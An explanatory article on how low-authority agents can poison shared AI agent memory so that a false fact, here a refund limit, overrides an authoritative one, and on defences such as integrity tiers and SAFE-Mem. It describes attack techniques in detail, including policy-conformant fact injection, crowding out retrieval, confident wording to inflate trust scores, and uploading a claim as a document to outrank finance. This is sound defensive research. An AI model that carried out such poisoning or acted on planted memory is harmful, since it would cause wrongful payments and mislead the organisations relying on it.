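# How low-authority agents can override higher-authority facts in shared agent memory, and what limits them

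## Shared agent memory and the ways a fact in it can be displaced

Shared agent memory is a persistent store of facts that several AI agents read from and write to. An override occurs when agents that consult the store start relying on a low-authority source's claim instead of a fact written by a more authoritative source. Causing an override does not require access to the more authoritative source. One agent with write permission can be enough if the store does not weigh claims by who wrote them.

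An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step of a task, carries it out with tools such as a database or a payment system, and uses the result to choose the following step. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an autonomous agent as planning with a language model and drawing on a local memory to drive its tools. Most earlier agents forgot everything when a task ended, a design that *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls episodic. Agents with persistent memory keep preferences, outcomes, permissions and past mistakes, and any of these records can influence or even authorise what the agent does weeks later.

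Organisations run such agents in teams, which need common facts. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent that updates a billing record. A planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard and a compliance system's audit trail then all depend on the new entry. With private memories, each system would have to discover the change for itself. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) adds that a guideline one agent works out can also serve others across users and departments. However, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that a single undivided pool, visible to every agent, collects facts that contradict each other and outdated facts that nobody removes.

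### Writing, retrieving and acting

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store. The write function W turns the agent's context (all the text the model is given) into a change in S. The retrieval function R takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. The model then reads those entries together with the current request and acts, and the cycle repeats.

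The system retrieves only some entries because a memory store soon holds more than a model can usefully read. In the common design that *SMSR* (2026) describes, the system converts the query and every entry into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between each entry's vector and the query's, and puts the k closest into the model's context. Because the ranking uses only closeness of meaning, an entry from the finance department and one from an anonymous customer rank alike if their wording is alike.

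Unlike a fixed library of company documents, an agent's memory grows out of whatever the agent processes during its work. An attacker's text can therefore enter memory through the same write function that stores useful experience.

### The claim record and the refund limit

Shared memory can be treated as a collection of claims, each of which assigns a value to a subject. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory item a key, a content, evidence about its origin, a timestamp and a status, which may be proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Margalit and colleagues record the writing agent, the content, the time and the provenance, and add a scope that determines who may read the entry. Six fields are enough to analyse authority: subject, value, writer, source, time and status. Writer and source need separate fields because an agent often records what someone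 else told it.

Suppose a retailer runs a team of support agents that share one memory. Each source of entries has a rank, called an authority tier. The finance department's register is in the top tier on money matters. A support-lead agent, which sets the team's working rules, is in the middle tier, and a ticket-reading agent, which summarises customers' messages, is in the bottom tier. Another agent looks up the refund limit before paying refunds. The register's January entry puts the limit at 200 euros, but in March the ticket-reading agent writes that it is 2,000.

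| Field | Established fact | Lower-authority claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | refund limit per order | refund limit per order |
| Value | 200 euros | 2,000 euros |
| Writer | the register's connector | ticket-reading agent |
| Source | finance register | a customer's ticket |
| Time | 12 January | 3 March |
| Status | confirmed | proposed |

Everything turns on what the memory does with the right-hand column, and on what the payment agent sees afterwards.

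### Four forms of override

Whether an override has happened depends on what the agents reading the memory do, not on what the memory contains. The false claim has done no harm if the memory keeps both values and the payment agent still stops at 200 euros. But if the agent pays 1,500, the established fact has been overridden, even if the register's entry is unchanged.

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts an attack as successful only when a later answer or action relies on the planted memory as if it were, for example, a policy or permission, when nobody entitled to express one had done so. Keeping or reporting the text does not count. The distinction between influence and support in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also applies here, because a false memory item can cause an action without giving any evidence for it.

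Readers can end up relying on the 2,000-euro claim in four ways.

The crudest way to displace a fact is to replace it. The store keeps only one value per subject, so a new write erases the old one. Nobody who reads the memory afterwards can tell that the limit was once 200.

Under supersession, the store keeps the 200-euro claim but marks it as replaced by a newer one. Memories need this operation because addresses, prices and limits change, and the history it leaves is valuable to an investigator. That history doesn't help the payment agent, because an ordinary lookup returns the current claim, which is now 2,000 euros.

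Both of these can follow from a single rule, last-write-wins, under which the newest claim on a subject replaces all earlier ones, whoever wrote it. For a subject s with stored claims c₁, …, cₙ, the rule is

current(s) = value(cⱼ), where cⱼ is the claim with the latest time.

The formula does not include the writer or the source. The rule comes from databases that keep several copies of the same data and need them all to agree. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, cite Dynamo, a storage system that exposes conflicting versions and in practice settles them this way. They object that every copy can converge on the same wrong value. The rule also puts facts that rarely change at a disadvantage. In the refund case, finance seldom changes the limit, so its claim is nearly always the older one. Finance could write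 200 again, but that would hold only until the next ticket.

Jlassi and colleagues measured how often last-write-wins makes an incorrect overwrite, which they counted whenever the right value was among the competing claims and the rule chose another. On a question-answering set built from web sources, this happened in 54 cases, or 12.2 per cent of those the rule decided. On a synthetic test of multi-agent memory, it happened in 777 cases, or 23.3 per cent. Neither test included an attacker, so these errors arose from sources that merely disagreed. An adversary who can choose when to write should cause them more often.

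A claim can also displace a fact by outnumbering it, even if the store has no rule about time. The store keeps every claim, the ticket-reading agent writes the 2,000-euro limit repeatedly in different wording, and a reader or a summarising step accepts the majority claim. Jlassi and colleagues list this among the basic failures of shared memory, in which a claim repeated often enough starts to be treated as if it had evidence behind it. Li and colleagues note that paraphrased copies spread over several pages can defeat defences that look for consensus among retrieved memories.

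Crowding out works through retrieval. Suppose the payment agent's lookup returns the four closest entries, and five notes drawn from tickets match the wording of its question better than the register's terse line does. The agent then reads four statements that the limit is 2,000 and never sees the register's figure of 200. The established fact is intact and still marked "confirmed", so an administrator who inspects the record will find nothing wrong. Crowding out can also happen without malice. Ding and colleagues warn that salient but wrong memories can push current evidence out of view, and *Memory as Middleware* describes memories that only add entries, in which duplicates and stale advice gradually degrade what agents retrieve.

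One possible defence is to tell the reader to prefer the register's claim. This could work when the claim is outnumbered, because the reader still sees it, but not when the claim has been crowded out of what the reader sees.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

We assume that the attacker controls only what one low-tier agent reads or writes. The attacker could be a customer who words a ticket so that the agent reading it records a false limit, or someone who has taken over the agent outright. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) distinguishes a malicious agent that writes false information directly from an honest one that processes hostile material and stores the result as trusted. It also describes an agent that behaves well for a long time to build trust before writing falsehoods.

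The attacker can edit the store only through the agent's ordinary write operation, cannot write under the name of the finance register, and cannot change the rules on who may read or write. These limits closely follow the threat model of Li and colleagues, whose adversary controls outside documents but cannot write to the memory directly or forge the record of which channel an input came through. Dash and colleagues set similar limits for a single agent and exclude memories shared by several users.

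The limits favor the defender, since real systems do suffer stolen passwords and badly protected databases. They still suit this problem, because an attacker who can log in as the finance register has no need to override it. The remaining case is harder: a genuine agent makes a permitted write through the proper interface, which access control alone would allow.

### Neighbouring failures

An honest mistake can cause the same unwarranted refunds, for example if the ticket-reading agent misreads "200.0" as "2000" and the payment agent acts on it. A memory usually has no information about intent, so a rule that stops the attacker should also stop the mistake. But an attacker can choose the one subject that benefits them and keep trying, whereas mistakes are spread more or less randomly over many subjects.

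A stale fact is one that the authority itself has since changed. For example, finance raises the limit to 250 euros, but the payment agent still reads 200. Margalit and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that keeps retrieving a customer's old shipping address. The remedy is faster and more complete updating. An attacker can also exploit staleness. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier document that contains a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The attacker relies on the agent to store the payment details without the expiry date that made the instruction harmless. In July, the agent sends money to an obsolete account.

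A legitimate correction is harder to separate from an attack, because the two look the same from inside the store. A customer might attach a genuine notice from finance showing that somebody mistyped the register's entry. The ticket-reading agent would then correctly contradict the top-tier source. Finance can resolve the conflict by confirming the new value, which then rests on finance's authority rather than the ticket's. A memory that rejects every contradiction from lower-authority sources would keep the typing error permanently.

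In a data leak, information flows in the opposite direction. Margalit and colleagues also give the example of a support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. The harm there is that the wrong agent has read the notes, whereas an override does harm by changing what readers believe. A system that prevents every leak can therefore still pay out 2,000 euros because of an override.

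### The systematic study of memory poisoning

Security researchers call the wider family of attacks memory poisoning. Work on it began before shared stores were common. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered one agent's model so that it spread false statements in a group chat. Other agents that saved the chat kept repeating the falsehoods later. The attacker in that study could rewrite a model's parameters, which is much more control than a customer has.

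Dash and colleagues give the fullest account of how false entries get into memory. They distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content. In the first, the agent stores something because of an explicit instruction in the input, which also supplies the content. In the second, a standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions to the model) is to save whatever seems relevant, and the model chooses what that is. In the third, compaction, a long history is condensed when it nears a size limit, and the summary is written into memory. In the fourth, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. They trace nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable, including the model's poor grasp of which text came from which source, compaction prompts that do not separate trusted from untrusted material, and the lack of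 any check between the decision to write and the write itself.

From these they derive six classes of attack and a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, the agent first performs a task that involves hostile material, and a judge model checks whether the attacker's content has reached memory. In a later session, a user asks a related question, and the judge checks whether the stored content affects the response. The table gives the results for two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. "Written" is the share of all cases in which the content reached memory, and "used" is the share of those written cases in which it later affected the response.

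| Attack class | How the false entry gets in | OpenClaw: written / used (%) | HERMES: written / used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | outside text asks the agent to remember it | 18.25 / 44.23 | 42.67 / 86.33 |
| Conditional command insertion | the request takes effect on a routine reply from the user | 67.89 / 13.79 | 76.00 / 92.76 |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | repetition makes it look important to the summariser | 45.10 / 11.31 | 85.17 / 69.86 |
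| Policy-conformant fact injection | it reads like an ordinary relevant fact | 8.33 / 5.93 | 64.50 / 42.12 |
| False precedent insertion | it poses as the record of an earlier success | 31.67 / 11.72 | 73.33 / 35.45 |
| Skill-procedure insertion | it becomes a step in a saved procedure | not applicable | 58.33 / 61.67 |

Policy-conformant fact injection is the nearest match to the refund case, since "the limit is 2,000 euros" contains no instruction and looks like ordinary business knowledge. Multiplying the two rates gives an end-to-end success rate of about 0.5 per cent on OpenClaw and 27 per cent on HERMES. Both systems ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from their memory designs. HERMES saves more freely, condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, and loads saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the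 agent calls a search tool.

Filters built to catch hidden commands are less effective against attacks that carry no explicit signs of manipulation, such as a false refund limit. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tried, detected 42.5 per cent of these attacks, compared with 84.4 per cent of those with explicit signs.

MPBench tests attacks that enter through one agent's own memory and counts them as successful whether or not a better source contradicts the false content, so it measures something narrower than an override. Chen and colleagues test something closer to an override. Each of their 310 cases starts from a workspace that holds current records and specifies which of them has authority. An attack succeeds only if the false content persists, the agent recalls and adopts it, and a checkable outside consequence follows. Across 24 combinations of agent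 system, memory and model, false content persisted in 84.2 per cent of cases and attacks met all the conditions in 50.3 per cent, so access to a correct record gave only partial protection in these tests.

The success of an attack also depends on the model. Li and colleagues ran MPBench cases on four models without any special defence and counted answers that endorsed or acted on the planted memory. The rate was 10.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5, 26.7 for GPT-5.6-terra, 41.1 for Qwen3.8-Flash and 49.8 for the much older GPT-4o-mini. Newer models do better on the whole, but even the lowest rate would be too high for a system that pays refunds all day. There is less evidence on memories that several users share, and it is older. *SMSR* cites an injection success rate of about 98 per cent against models of the GPT-4 generation for MINJA, a 2025 attack in which an ordinary user plants entries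 by asking the agent questions.

### How OWASP classes the risk

OWASP, a community best known for its ranked lists of software security risks, includes Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). In Sotiropoulos's summary, attackers place forged or misleading content in an agent's short-term context or long-term memory, and the agent treats it as truth in later tasks. The list drew on more than 100 contributors, and its review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

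OWASP made ASI06 a separate entry because hostile content in memory persists. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), by a co-lead of ASI06, describes a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer who approved the installation of a routine software package could let hostile content into the agent's persistent memory, where it influenced later sessions in unrelated projects. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt. The attack relied on an installed package, which gave the attacker more access than a customer has through a support ticket.

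ASI06 is broader than override because it covers any false content in memory, including content that no more authoritative source contradicts. Neighbouring entries cover cases at the edges of the threat model. An attacker who uses the finance register's credentials falls under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, and one who forges messages between agents falls under ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. If an attacker controls the ticket-reading agent, ASI10, Rogue Agents, applies alongside ASI06. The wrongful refunds, and any actions other agents take because of them, fall under ASI08, Cascading Failures.

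## Authority tiers: what is ranked, and over which subjects

Authority is a source's standing to settle a question. The finance register has authority over the refund limit because the retailer has decided that finance sets it. An authority tier is a source's rank on a given subject, which a memory can use to resolve conflicting claims. Authority is easy to confuse with write permission, reliability, stated confidence and recency, and a memory that relies on one of these instead will sometimes accept the ticket's claim over the register's.

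Write permission determines who may add to the store. The ticket-reading agent needs this permission to do its job, but nobody has authorized that agent to set the refund limit. The finance director can set the limit without having an account on the memory store.

Reliability is how often a source is right. Suppose a monitoring agent copies the limit from the retailer's website and makes one error in 1,000, while finance's clerks mistype one register entry in 200. The agent is more reliable, but it has no authority to set the limit. The database company SurrealDB makes the same distinction in the documentation for its Agent Memory product, where "authoritative" means curated by the customer, and such material may still be false.

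Stated confidence is the writer's estimate of how likely a claim is to be correct. The ticket-reading agent may be justifiably 99 per cent sure that the ticket says 2,000, while software reading a blurred scan of a finance memo is only 60 per cent sure of the figure 200. The memo still outranks the ticket, although somebody should check the scan. SurrealDB's *The accuracy promise* describes separate fields for confidence in a fact and trust in its source.

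Ranking claims by recency favours the ticket, because its claim is newer. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a commercial service in which newer facts replace older ones on the same topic. That rule works for users changing their own preferences, but not for a refund limit that any customer's ticket can contradict.

### Biba's integrity levels

The formal ancestor of authority tiers is a model that Ken Biba set out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military computers already had rules against leaking secrets, but these could not protect a database of transport routes that many programs needed to read and almost none should change. Biba therefore gave every subject (an active program) and every object (a stored item) an integrity level, separate from its secrecy level. Writing I(x) for the level of x, his strict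 integrity policy has two main rules:

- a subject s may read an object o only if I(s) ≤ I(o);
- a subject s may write to an object o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).

Another rule stops a subject from asking a more privileged one to act for it. Together, the reading and writing rules also stop indirect tampering. If s reads o₁ and then writes to o₂, the rules require I(o₂) ≤ I(s) ≤ I(o₁). The same holds at every later step, so information cannot reach an object above the level where it started.

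In the refund case, suppose the register's entry and the payment ledger are at level 3, the support-lead agent is at level 2, and the tickets and the ticket-reading agent are at level 1. The payment agent must run at level 3 to write to the ledger. Strict integrity prevents the ticket-reading agent from changing the limit, directly or through the support lead. That agent can still store its own claim at level 1, but the payment agent cannot read anything at that level, so repeating the claim or crowding out the register's entry does not affect the payment agent. But the payment agent cannot read the customer's refund request either. At level 1 it could read the request but not record a payment.

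Biba's low-water-mark policy removes the restriction on reading and lowers the reader instead. After s reads o, its new level is

I′(s) = min(I(s), I(o)).

The payment agent can now open the ticket, but doing so lowers it from level 3 to level 1. It can still look up the limit but can no longer write to the ledger, so no ticket can lead to a payment, whether wrongful or legitimate. MITRE's report describes the policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lose the access it needs to do its work and can recover only by restarting. For an agent built on a language model, restarting means clearing its context, so it would forget what the customer asked for.

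Biba also described a looser policy, called the ring policy, which keeps the rule on writing but lets subjects read anything. Under this policy, the refund desk can operate and the ticket-reading agent still cannot edit the register, but the payment agent may believe the ticket and pay 1,500 euros on its own authority. Biba leaves each program to check what it reads, which is hard for language models because they often lose track of where text came from. According to Young's *Modeling Integrity*, only strict integrity had much lasting influence.

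### Authority depends on the subject

So far the finance register has stood above the ticket on a single ladder. But suppose finance's software notes that a customer asked for 50 euros, and the ticket itself shows 80. The ticket is the better authority on what the customer wrote. No reordering of a single ladder can fix this, because raising the ticket above the register would also give it control of the refund limit. A tier therefore has to depend on both the source and the subject. The retailer's tiers might look like this:

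| Question | Finance register | Support-lead agent | Customer's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the refund limit? | top | middle | bottom |
| Which tickets should the team answer first? | bottom | top | bottom |
| What did the customer write? | bottom | middle | top |

Biba recognized that a single ranking was not enough. His integrity levels combined a class, such as "secret", with a set of compartments for functional areas, such as logistics or budget control. One level is at or above another only if its class is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. A program trusted only with budgets therefore has no authority over logistics, even if its class is higher.

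Dividing authority by topic is difficult when a statement falls under two topics. The ticket has authority on the statement "A customer wrote that the refund limit is 2,000 euros," which is true, but the statement is also about the refund limit. A memory has to keep it available as a report of what the customer wrote without treating it as a source for the actual limit.

### SAFE-Mem: ranking what a claim may be used for

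To deal with this, Li and colleagues' system, SAFE-Mem, ranks five kinds of use for a claim by how strongly each binds the agent's conduct.

| Kind, from weakest to strongest | What the claim does once the agent adopts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | reports what a source asserted | a customer wrote that the limit is 2,000 euros |
| Attribute | fixes answers about a person or thing | this customer lives in Lyon |
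| Preference | guides choices made for someone | finance prefers bank transfers |
| Rule | governs every occasion that meets a condition | every refund needs an order number |
| Permission | changes what the agent may do or whom it may trust | the agent may refund up to 200 euros |

Every claim c has three labels. A language model assigns its kind, κ(c), from the wording. Its authority, α(c), is the strongest kind its source may establish, and its scope is the set of parties over whom that authority holds. The system determines authority and scope from the text's arrival channel, which the attacker cannot forge.

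The governing principle is that authority over a principal, meaning a person or body the agent works for, comes only from that principal. A principal's own message can establish anything up to a permission, but only over that principal. Another participant in a conversation can establish attributes of themselves. Web pages, emails, documents and the outputs of tools can establish only descriptions, even if the text claims to come from the account's owner. A claim then serves at its effective level,

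λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)).

If a ticket contains the claim that agents may refund 2,000 euros, the claim is worded as a permission but serves only as a description because it comes from a ticket.

When a request arrives, a model that sees only the request decides what kind of claim the answer needs (u) and which party the request concerns (t). The system admits a claim c only if λ(c) ≥ u and, for any use above description, t is within the claim's scope. For example, the system can't use the ticket's claim to answer "How much may I refund?", which needs a permission, but can use it to answer "What did the customer say about the limit?", which needs only a description. The system applies this test before it ranks claims by similarity, so inadmissible claims can't displace admissible ones, however many there are. It checks again when the agent calls a tool, and refuses the call if an identifier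 such as an account number comes only from entries too weak for the request.

In SAFE-Mem, a new claim takes the lowest authority of anything in the model's context when it extracts the claim. This applies Biba's low-water mark to claims instead of agents, so an agent can read a low-authority ticket without losing its own authority. To keep every claim from ending up at the lowest level, SAFE-Mem separately processes a principal's explicit requests to remember something, using only the principal's own sentences. If a principal asks the agent to remember something from a document, the authority of the document's claim rises, but no higher than the level for the kind of claim the principal asked for.

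The refund desk does not fit this design perfectly. The register's entry reaches memory through a connector, so it counts as tool output and is only a description until a principal asks the agent to keep it. SAFE-Mem also limits authority by party, not by subject within an organisation, so finance's authority would cover only the finance department. The retailer would have to treat the whole company as one principal and decide for itself which department speaks for it on money.

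### How well SAFE-Mem works

Li and colleagues stored all the cases of MPBench, the memory-poisoning benchmark from Dash and colleagues, in one principal's memory. Besides attack success, they measured recall, the share of explicit requests to remember something that the agent later honoured, and restraint, the share of harmless but suggestive cases in which it did not assert the suggestion as a fact about the user. These are the results for GPT-5.6-terra:

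| Defence | Attack success (%) | Recall (%) | Restraint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 75.9 | 35.1 |
| A-MemGuard (checks for consensus among memories) | 13.1 | 70.3 | 42.1 |
| TMA-NM (withholds everything derived from outside content) | 2.7 | 9.6 | 94.7 |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

TMA-NM stops about as many attacks as SAFE-Mem but fails to retain nine-tenths of what users ask it to remember, because most of those requests arrive with outside material. On the other three models, SAFE-Mem reduced attack success to between 1.5 and 6.2 per cent. It needed 18 to 20 per cent more model calls than an undefended memory, compared with 88 per cent more for A-MemGuard.

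SAFE-Mem achieves this without keeping false claims out of the store. On GPT-5.6-terra it stored the attacker's content in 38.0 per cent of cases, more often than the undefended memory did, but that content reached the model's context in only 1.1 per cent. Showing inadmissible claims with a warning label, instead of withholding them, raised attack success from 2.6 to 6.2 per cent on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2 to 19.6 per cent on the older GPT-4o-mini.

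The SAFE-Mem evaluation also included attacks rewritten to target the design, for example by signing a document in the account owner's name or inserting a fake request to remember the document. The most effective rewrite raised attack success against an undefended Claude Haiku 5.5 by 20 points. Against SAFE-Mem, no rewrite added more than 1.4 points on any of the three models tested, and no document gained more authority than a description.

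The experiment closest to shared agent memory used EHRAgent, which answers questions about patient records from a memory that several users share. A hostile user planted entries so that questions about one patient would fetch another's records. Without a defence, 69.0 per cent of the attacks led the agent to run code for the wrong patient. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted such code for 72.4 per cent of the victim's questions, but a scope check stopped it from running because the patient identifier came from entries with authority only over the hostile user. Without that check, 44.4 per cent of the attacks led the agent to run the code. Giving every user a private memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4 per cent of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0 per cent for SAFE-Mem.

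These results are strong, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE-Mem does not cover attacks that use a false fact without borrowing anyone's authority. The refund limit is close to this case. SAFE-Mem's instructions for classifying requests treat factual questions about the world as needing only a description, and "What is the refund limit?" could be read that way. The ticket's claim would then be admissible. The system looks for contradictions only among the claims it retrieves, so the register's claim would prevail only if it had been retrieved too and had higher authority. On GPT-5.6-terra, the classifier judged a description sufficient for 4.8 per cent of the requests in attacks meant to override a policy and 10.8 per cent in attacks meant to extract data. On GPT-4o-mini, the figure for data extraction was 29.8 per cent. A payment agent should therefore ask what it is permitted to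 pay rather than what the limit is.

### Separate namespaces in AWS

Commercial products use simpler forms of ranking. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends dividing memory into namespaces, which work much like folders, and giving each agent access only to those it needs. Agents may share a namespace if it was deliberately designed for sharing. The retailer could keep its refund policy in a namespace that every agent can read but only the register's connector can write to.

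This arrangement defines authority as write permission for each namespace, which gives much the same protection as Biba's ring policy. The ticket-reading agent cannot replace or supersede the 200-euro limit, but it can still record 2,000 euros in its own namespace. If the payment agent searches both namespaces, the permissions do not determine which figure it should use, so it should look up limits only in the finance namespace. AWS also suggests using cryptographic signatures to detect altered records. These would not expose the false limit, because an authorised agent wrote it and its signature would be valid.

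The protection can be only as fine as the partitions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026) says developers can divide memories by up to five keys of their own, such as organisation or team, which makes it easier to match namespaces to subjects. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* describes a further layer that can tie the namespace in a request to the caller's identity. But that layer cannot check each record in a batch write separately, so a retailer that relies on it to protect individual records should deny batch writes to low-tier agents.

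### Curated knowledge above conversation in SurrealDB

SurrealDB keeps everything in one store and ranks claims by how they arrived. *Unified substrate and authority* assigns high default trust to uploaded documents and operators' entries, and lower trust to conversations and anything derived from them. In its example, a company's documents allow returns for 30 days, but a customer says the policy is 60 days. The software leaves the 30-day record unchanged, stores the customer's belief separately and flags the disagreement. The agent should then answer from the 30-day record.

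Under the rules in SurrealDB's *Reconciliation and supersession*, a newer claim can replace an older one only if both came from the same kind of source. Otherwise, the software keeps both claims and adds an "uncertainty" record that names them. The ticket-reading agent's summary, stored as part of a conversation, therefore cannot replace a limit that came from a document.

This protection is weaker against an agent that can choose how to submit its claim. According to SurrealDB's *Agent guide (AGENTS.md)*, a single write permission covers conversations, individual facts and document uploads. A compromised agent with that permission could upload the 2,000-euro limit as a document, which could then supersede finance's older one. It could also write the limit as a bare subject-relation-object statement, which has even higher default trust than a document in SurrealDB. The remedy is to keep finance's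 policy in a separate scope (SurrealDB's term for a partition of the data) where the ticket-reading agent has no write permission. SurrealDB's *Contexts and scope* explains how to set these restrictions. But the software looks for conflicts only within one scope, so it may not flag a false limit stored in another. That seems hard to reconcile with the return-window example, in which the customer's belief is stored under the customer's own scope.

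SurrealDB's tiers are also coarse. Every conversational message has the same default trust, so a finance manager and a customer rank equally in chat. The company advises agents to use curated records for prices and policies, and conversations for preferences and stated beliefs. This makes authority depend somewhat on the subject, but only if agents follow the advice.

### Equal tiers that disagree

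Suppose the finance register gives the limit as 200 euros, while a handbook that finance also publishes gives 250. Both are in the top tier on this subject. Biba's rules let a subject write to an object at its own level, so either writer can overwrite the other's entry, and the later write stands. Li and colleagues' system marks conflicting claims of equal authority as contested, and the agent reports the disagreement. In SurrealDB, the result depends on how the figures were entered, regardless of what finance intended. If both came from uploaded documents, the newer one normally replaces the older. If an operator typed in the register's figure directly, both stay and the software records an uncertainty.

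Ranking by authority can rule out the ticket here, but it does not settle which of finance's two records to follow. A fixed tie-break would select one without giving it more authority than the other. The payment agent does not need a tie-break for most refunds, because refunds of up to 200 euros are within both limits. It can pay those and refer anything between 200 and 250 euros to finance.

### A top-tier fact that has gone stale

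If finance has raised the limit to 250 euros but the register still shows 200, the old entry keeps its top rank, even though it is now only evidence of what finance had decided by January. Ranking by tier alone would keep the old figure in place indefinitely.

Once the new figure reaches memory, dates become useful, because finance is entitled to change its own decisions. A sensible rule compares tiers first and uses dates only to choose between claims from the same source. SAFE-Mem's conflict rule has no exception for claims from the same source, so it would treat two contradictory statements by one principal as contested, even if the later one was plainly an update. Even so, Li and colleagues found that SAFE-Mem raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 64.1 to 78.2 per cent on 78 questions about updated facts from LongMemEval, a test of long-term chat memory.

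Dates do not help while the new figure is missing. The only sign of the change may be a support-lead agent's note or a customer's ticket that mentions 250 euros. Neither has the authority to replace the register's figure, although either could prompt someone to ask finance. A review date on the register's entry would also show the payment agent when the figure was overdue for confirmation, without letting the ticket change the limit.

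## How a source's authority is determined

Ranking the finance register above customers' tickets protects the refund limit only if the memory places each new claim in the right tier. Suppose the ticket that mentions 2,000 euros reads like an official notice and states that finance has confirmed the new limit. The memory could judge the resulting claim by its wording, by the past accuracy of the agent that wrote it, or by the authenticated channel through which it arrived. These bases give different results:

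| Basis | Evidence in the refund case | Trust | What an attacker needs in order to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim's wording | firm and official-sounding | high | better wording |
| The writer's track record | the ticket-reading agent has summarised thousands of tickets correctly | high | a period of good behaviour, or an honest agent to mislead |
| The authenticated channel | the public ticket form | low | stolen credentials or control of a trusted system |

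### Trusting a claim's own wording

Wording carries some information, because honest writers tend to hedge when they are unsure. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested how much a memory can gain from it. The study's memory system, Nous, stores a probability for every possible value of a subject instead of one current value. For example, it might give 200 euros a probability of 0.9 and 2,000 euros a probability of 0.1. Each incoming claim has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If the claim asserts the value x and there are k possible values, the chance of seeing that claim when the true value is v is

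L(x | v) = r if v = x, and (1 − r)/(k − 1) otherwise.

Nous applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the old probability of each value by L and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The parameter r determines how far a claim moves the probabilities.

The Bayesian update is of little use if every claim has the same r. On part of LoCoMo, a test built from long conversations, Singh replaced the update with last-write-wins. The score rose from 69.6 to 72.5 when a language model graded the answers, and fell from 36.8 to 36.3 on a stricter measure of word overlap. Neither change means much, since on the full test the choice of measure alone moved Nous's score by 27.5 points. LoCoMo also contains few contradictions. In a simulation with many contradictions, the update with a constant r found the current value 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for last-write-wins. When r matched each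 source's true reliability, the update found the current value every time.

Singh then had a language model estimate r from the wording of each claim, so that "maybe" lowered r and "confirmed" raised it. Singh tested this on 60 invented scenarios in five groups. In four groups, confidently worded claims were usually true, and Nous averaged 100 per cent, compared with 67 for last-write-wins and 90 for a language model that read all the statements in order. In the fifth group, where the true value was hedged and a false one was stated firmly, Nous got every scenario wrong.

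An attacker can create the conditions of that last group at will. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, the model gave them a mean reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged wording. Singh wrote the claims and built the scorer, so the result shows that such a score can be manipulated but doesn't show that any particular product would fail.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of the same weakness. It tested a medical-records agent protected by a trust score based on checks of each entry's content, including its relevance, the safety of its code and known signs of poisoning. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidate entries, all with the maximum score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates,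 including harmless ones. The paper concludes that the defence worked as a "confidence filter", which let attacks through when the model had high confidence in them.

The agents that read a memory have the same bias. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models, three of them from 2024, a false note that a user called Alice was an administrator, then had them decide which of her access requests to grant. All five wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests, whether the note simply asserted her status or falsely cited a "system of record". When the note called her "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0 and 40 per cent. The forged citation made no difference because the firm wording was already enough. A payment agent left to judge how official a claim sounds would therefore favour the customer who writes most firmly.

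### Why a signal the attacker can write cannot anchor trust

These failures have a common structure. An anchor, in this context, is whatever sets the highest level of trust a claim can reach. The argument against using wording as an anchor has four premises:

1. The attacker chooses the wording of the claim.
2. The memory computes its trust score from the wording alone.
3. Some wordings earn a high score.
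4. The attacker can use such a wording to assert a false value.

A false claim can therefore earn a high score, so the score does not limit how much trust an attacker can gain.

Premise 1 is part of the threat model, since customers write their own tickets. Premise 2 would fail if the scorer also compared the claim with the finance register. But that comparison would work only if the memory already treated the register as authoritative, and the claim's wording would no longer determine its authority. A designer could avoid premise 3 by having the scorer give every claim a low score, as GPT-4o-mini did, but the memory would then be empty.

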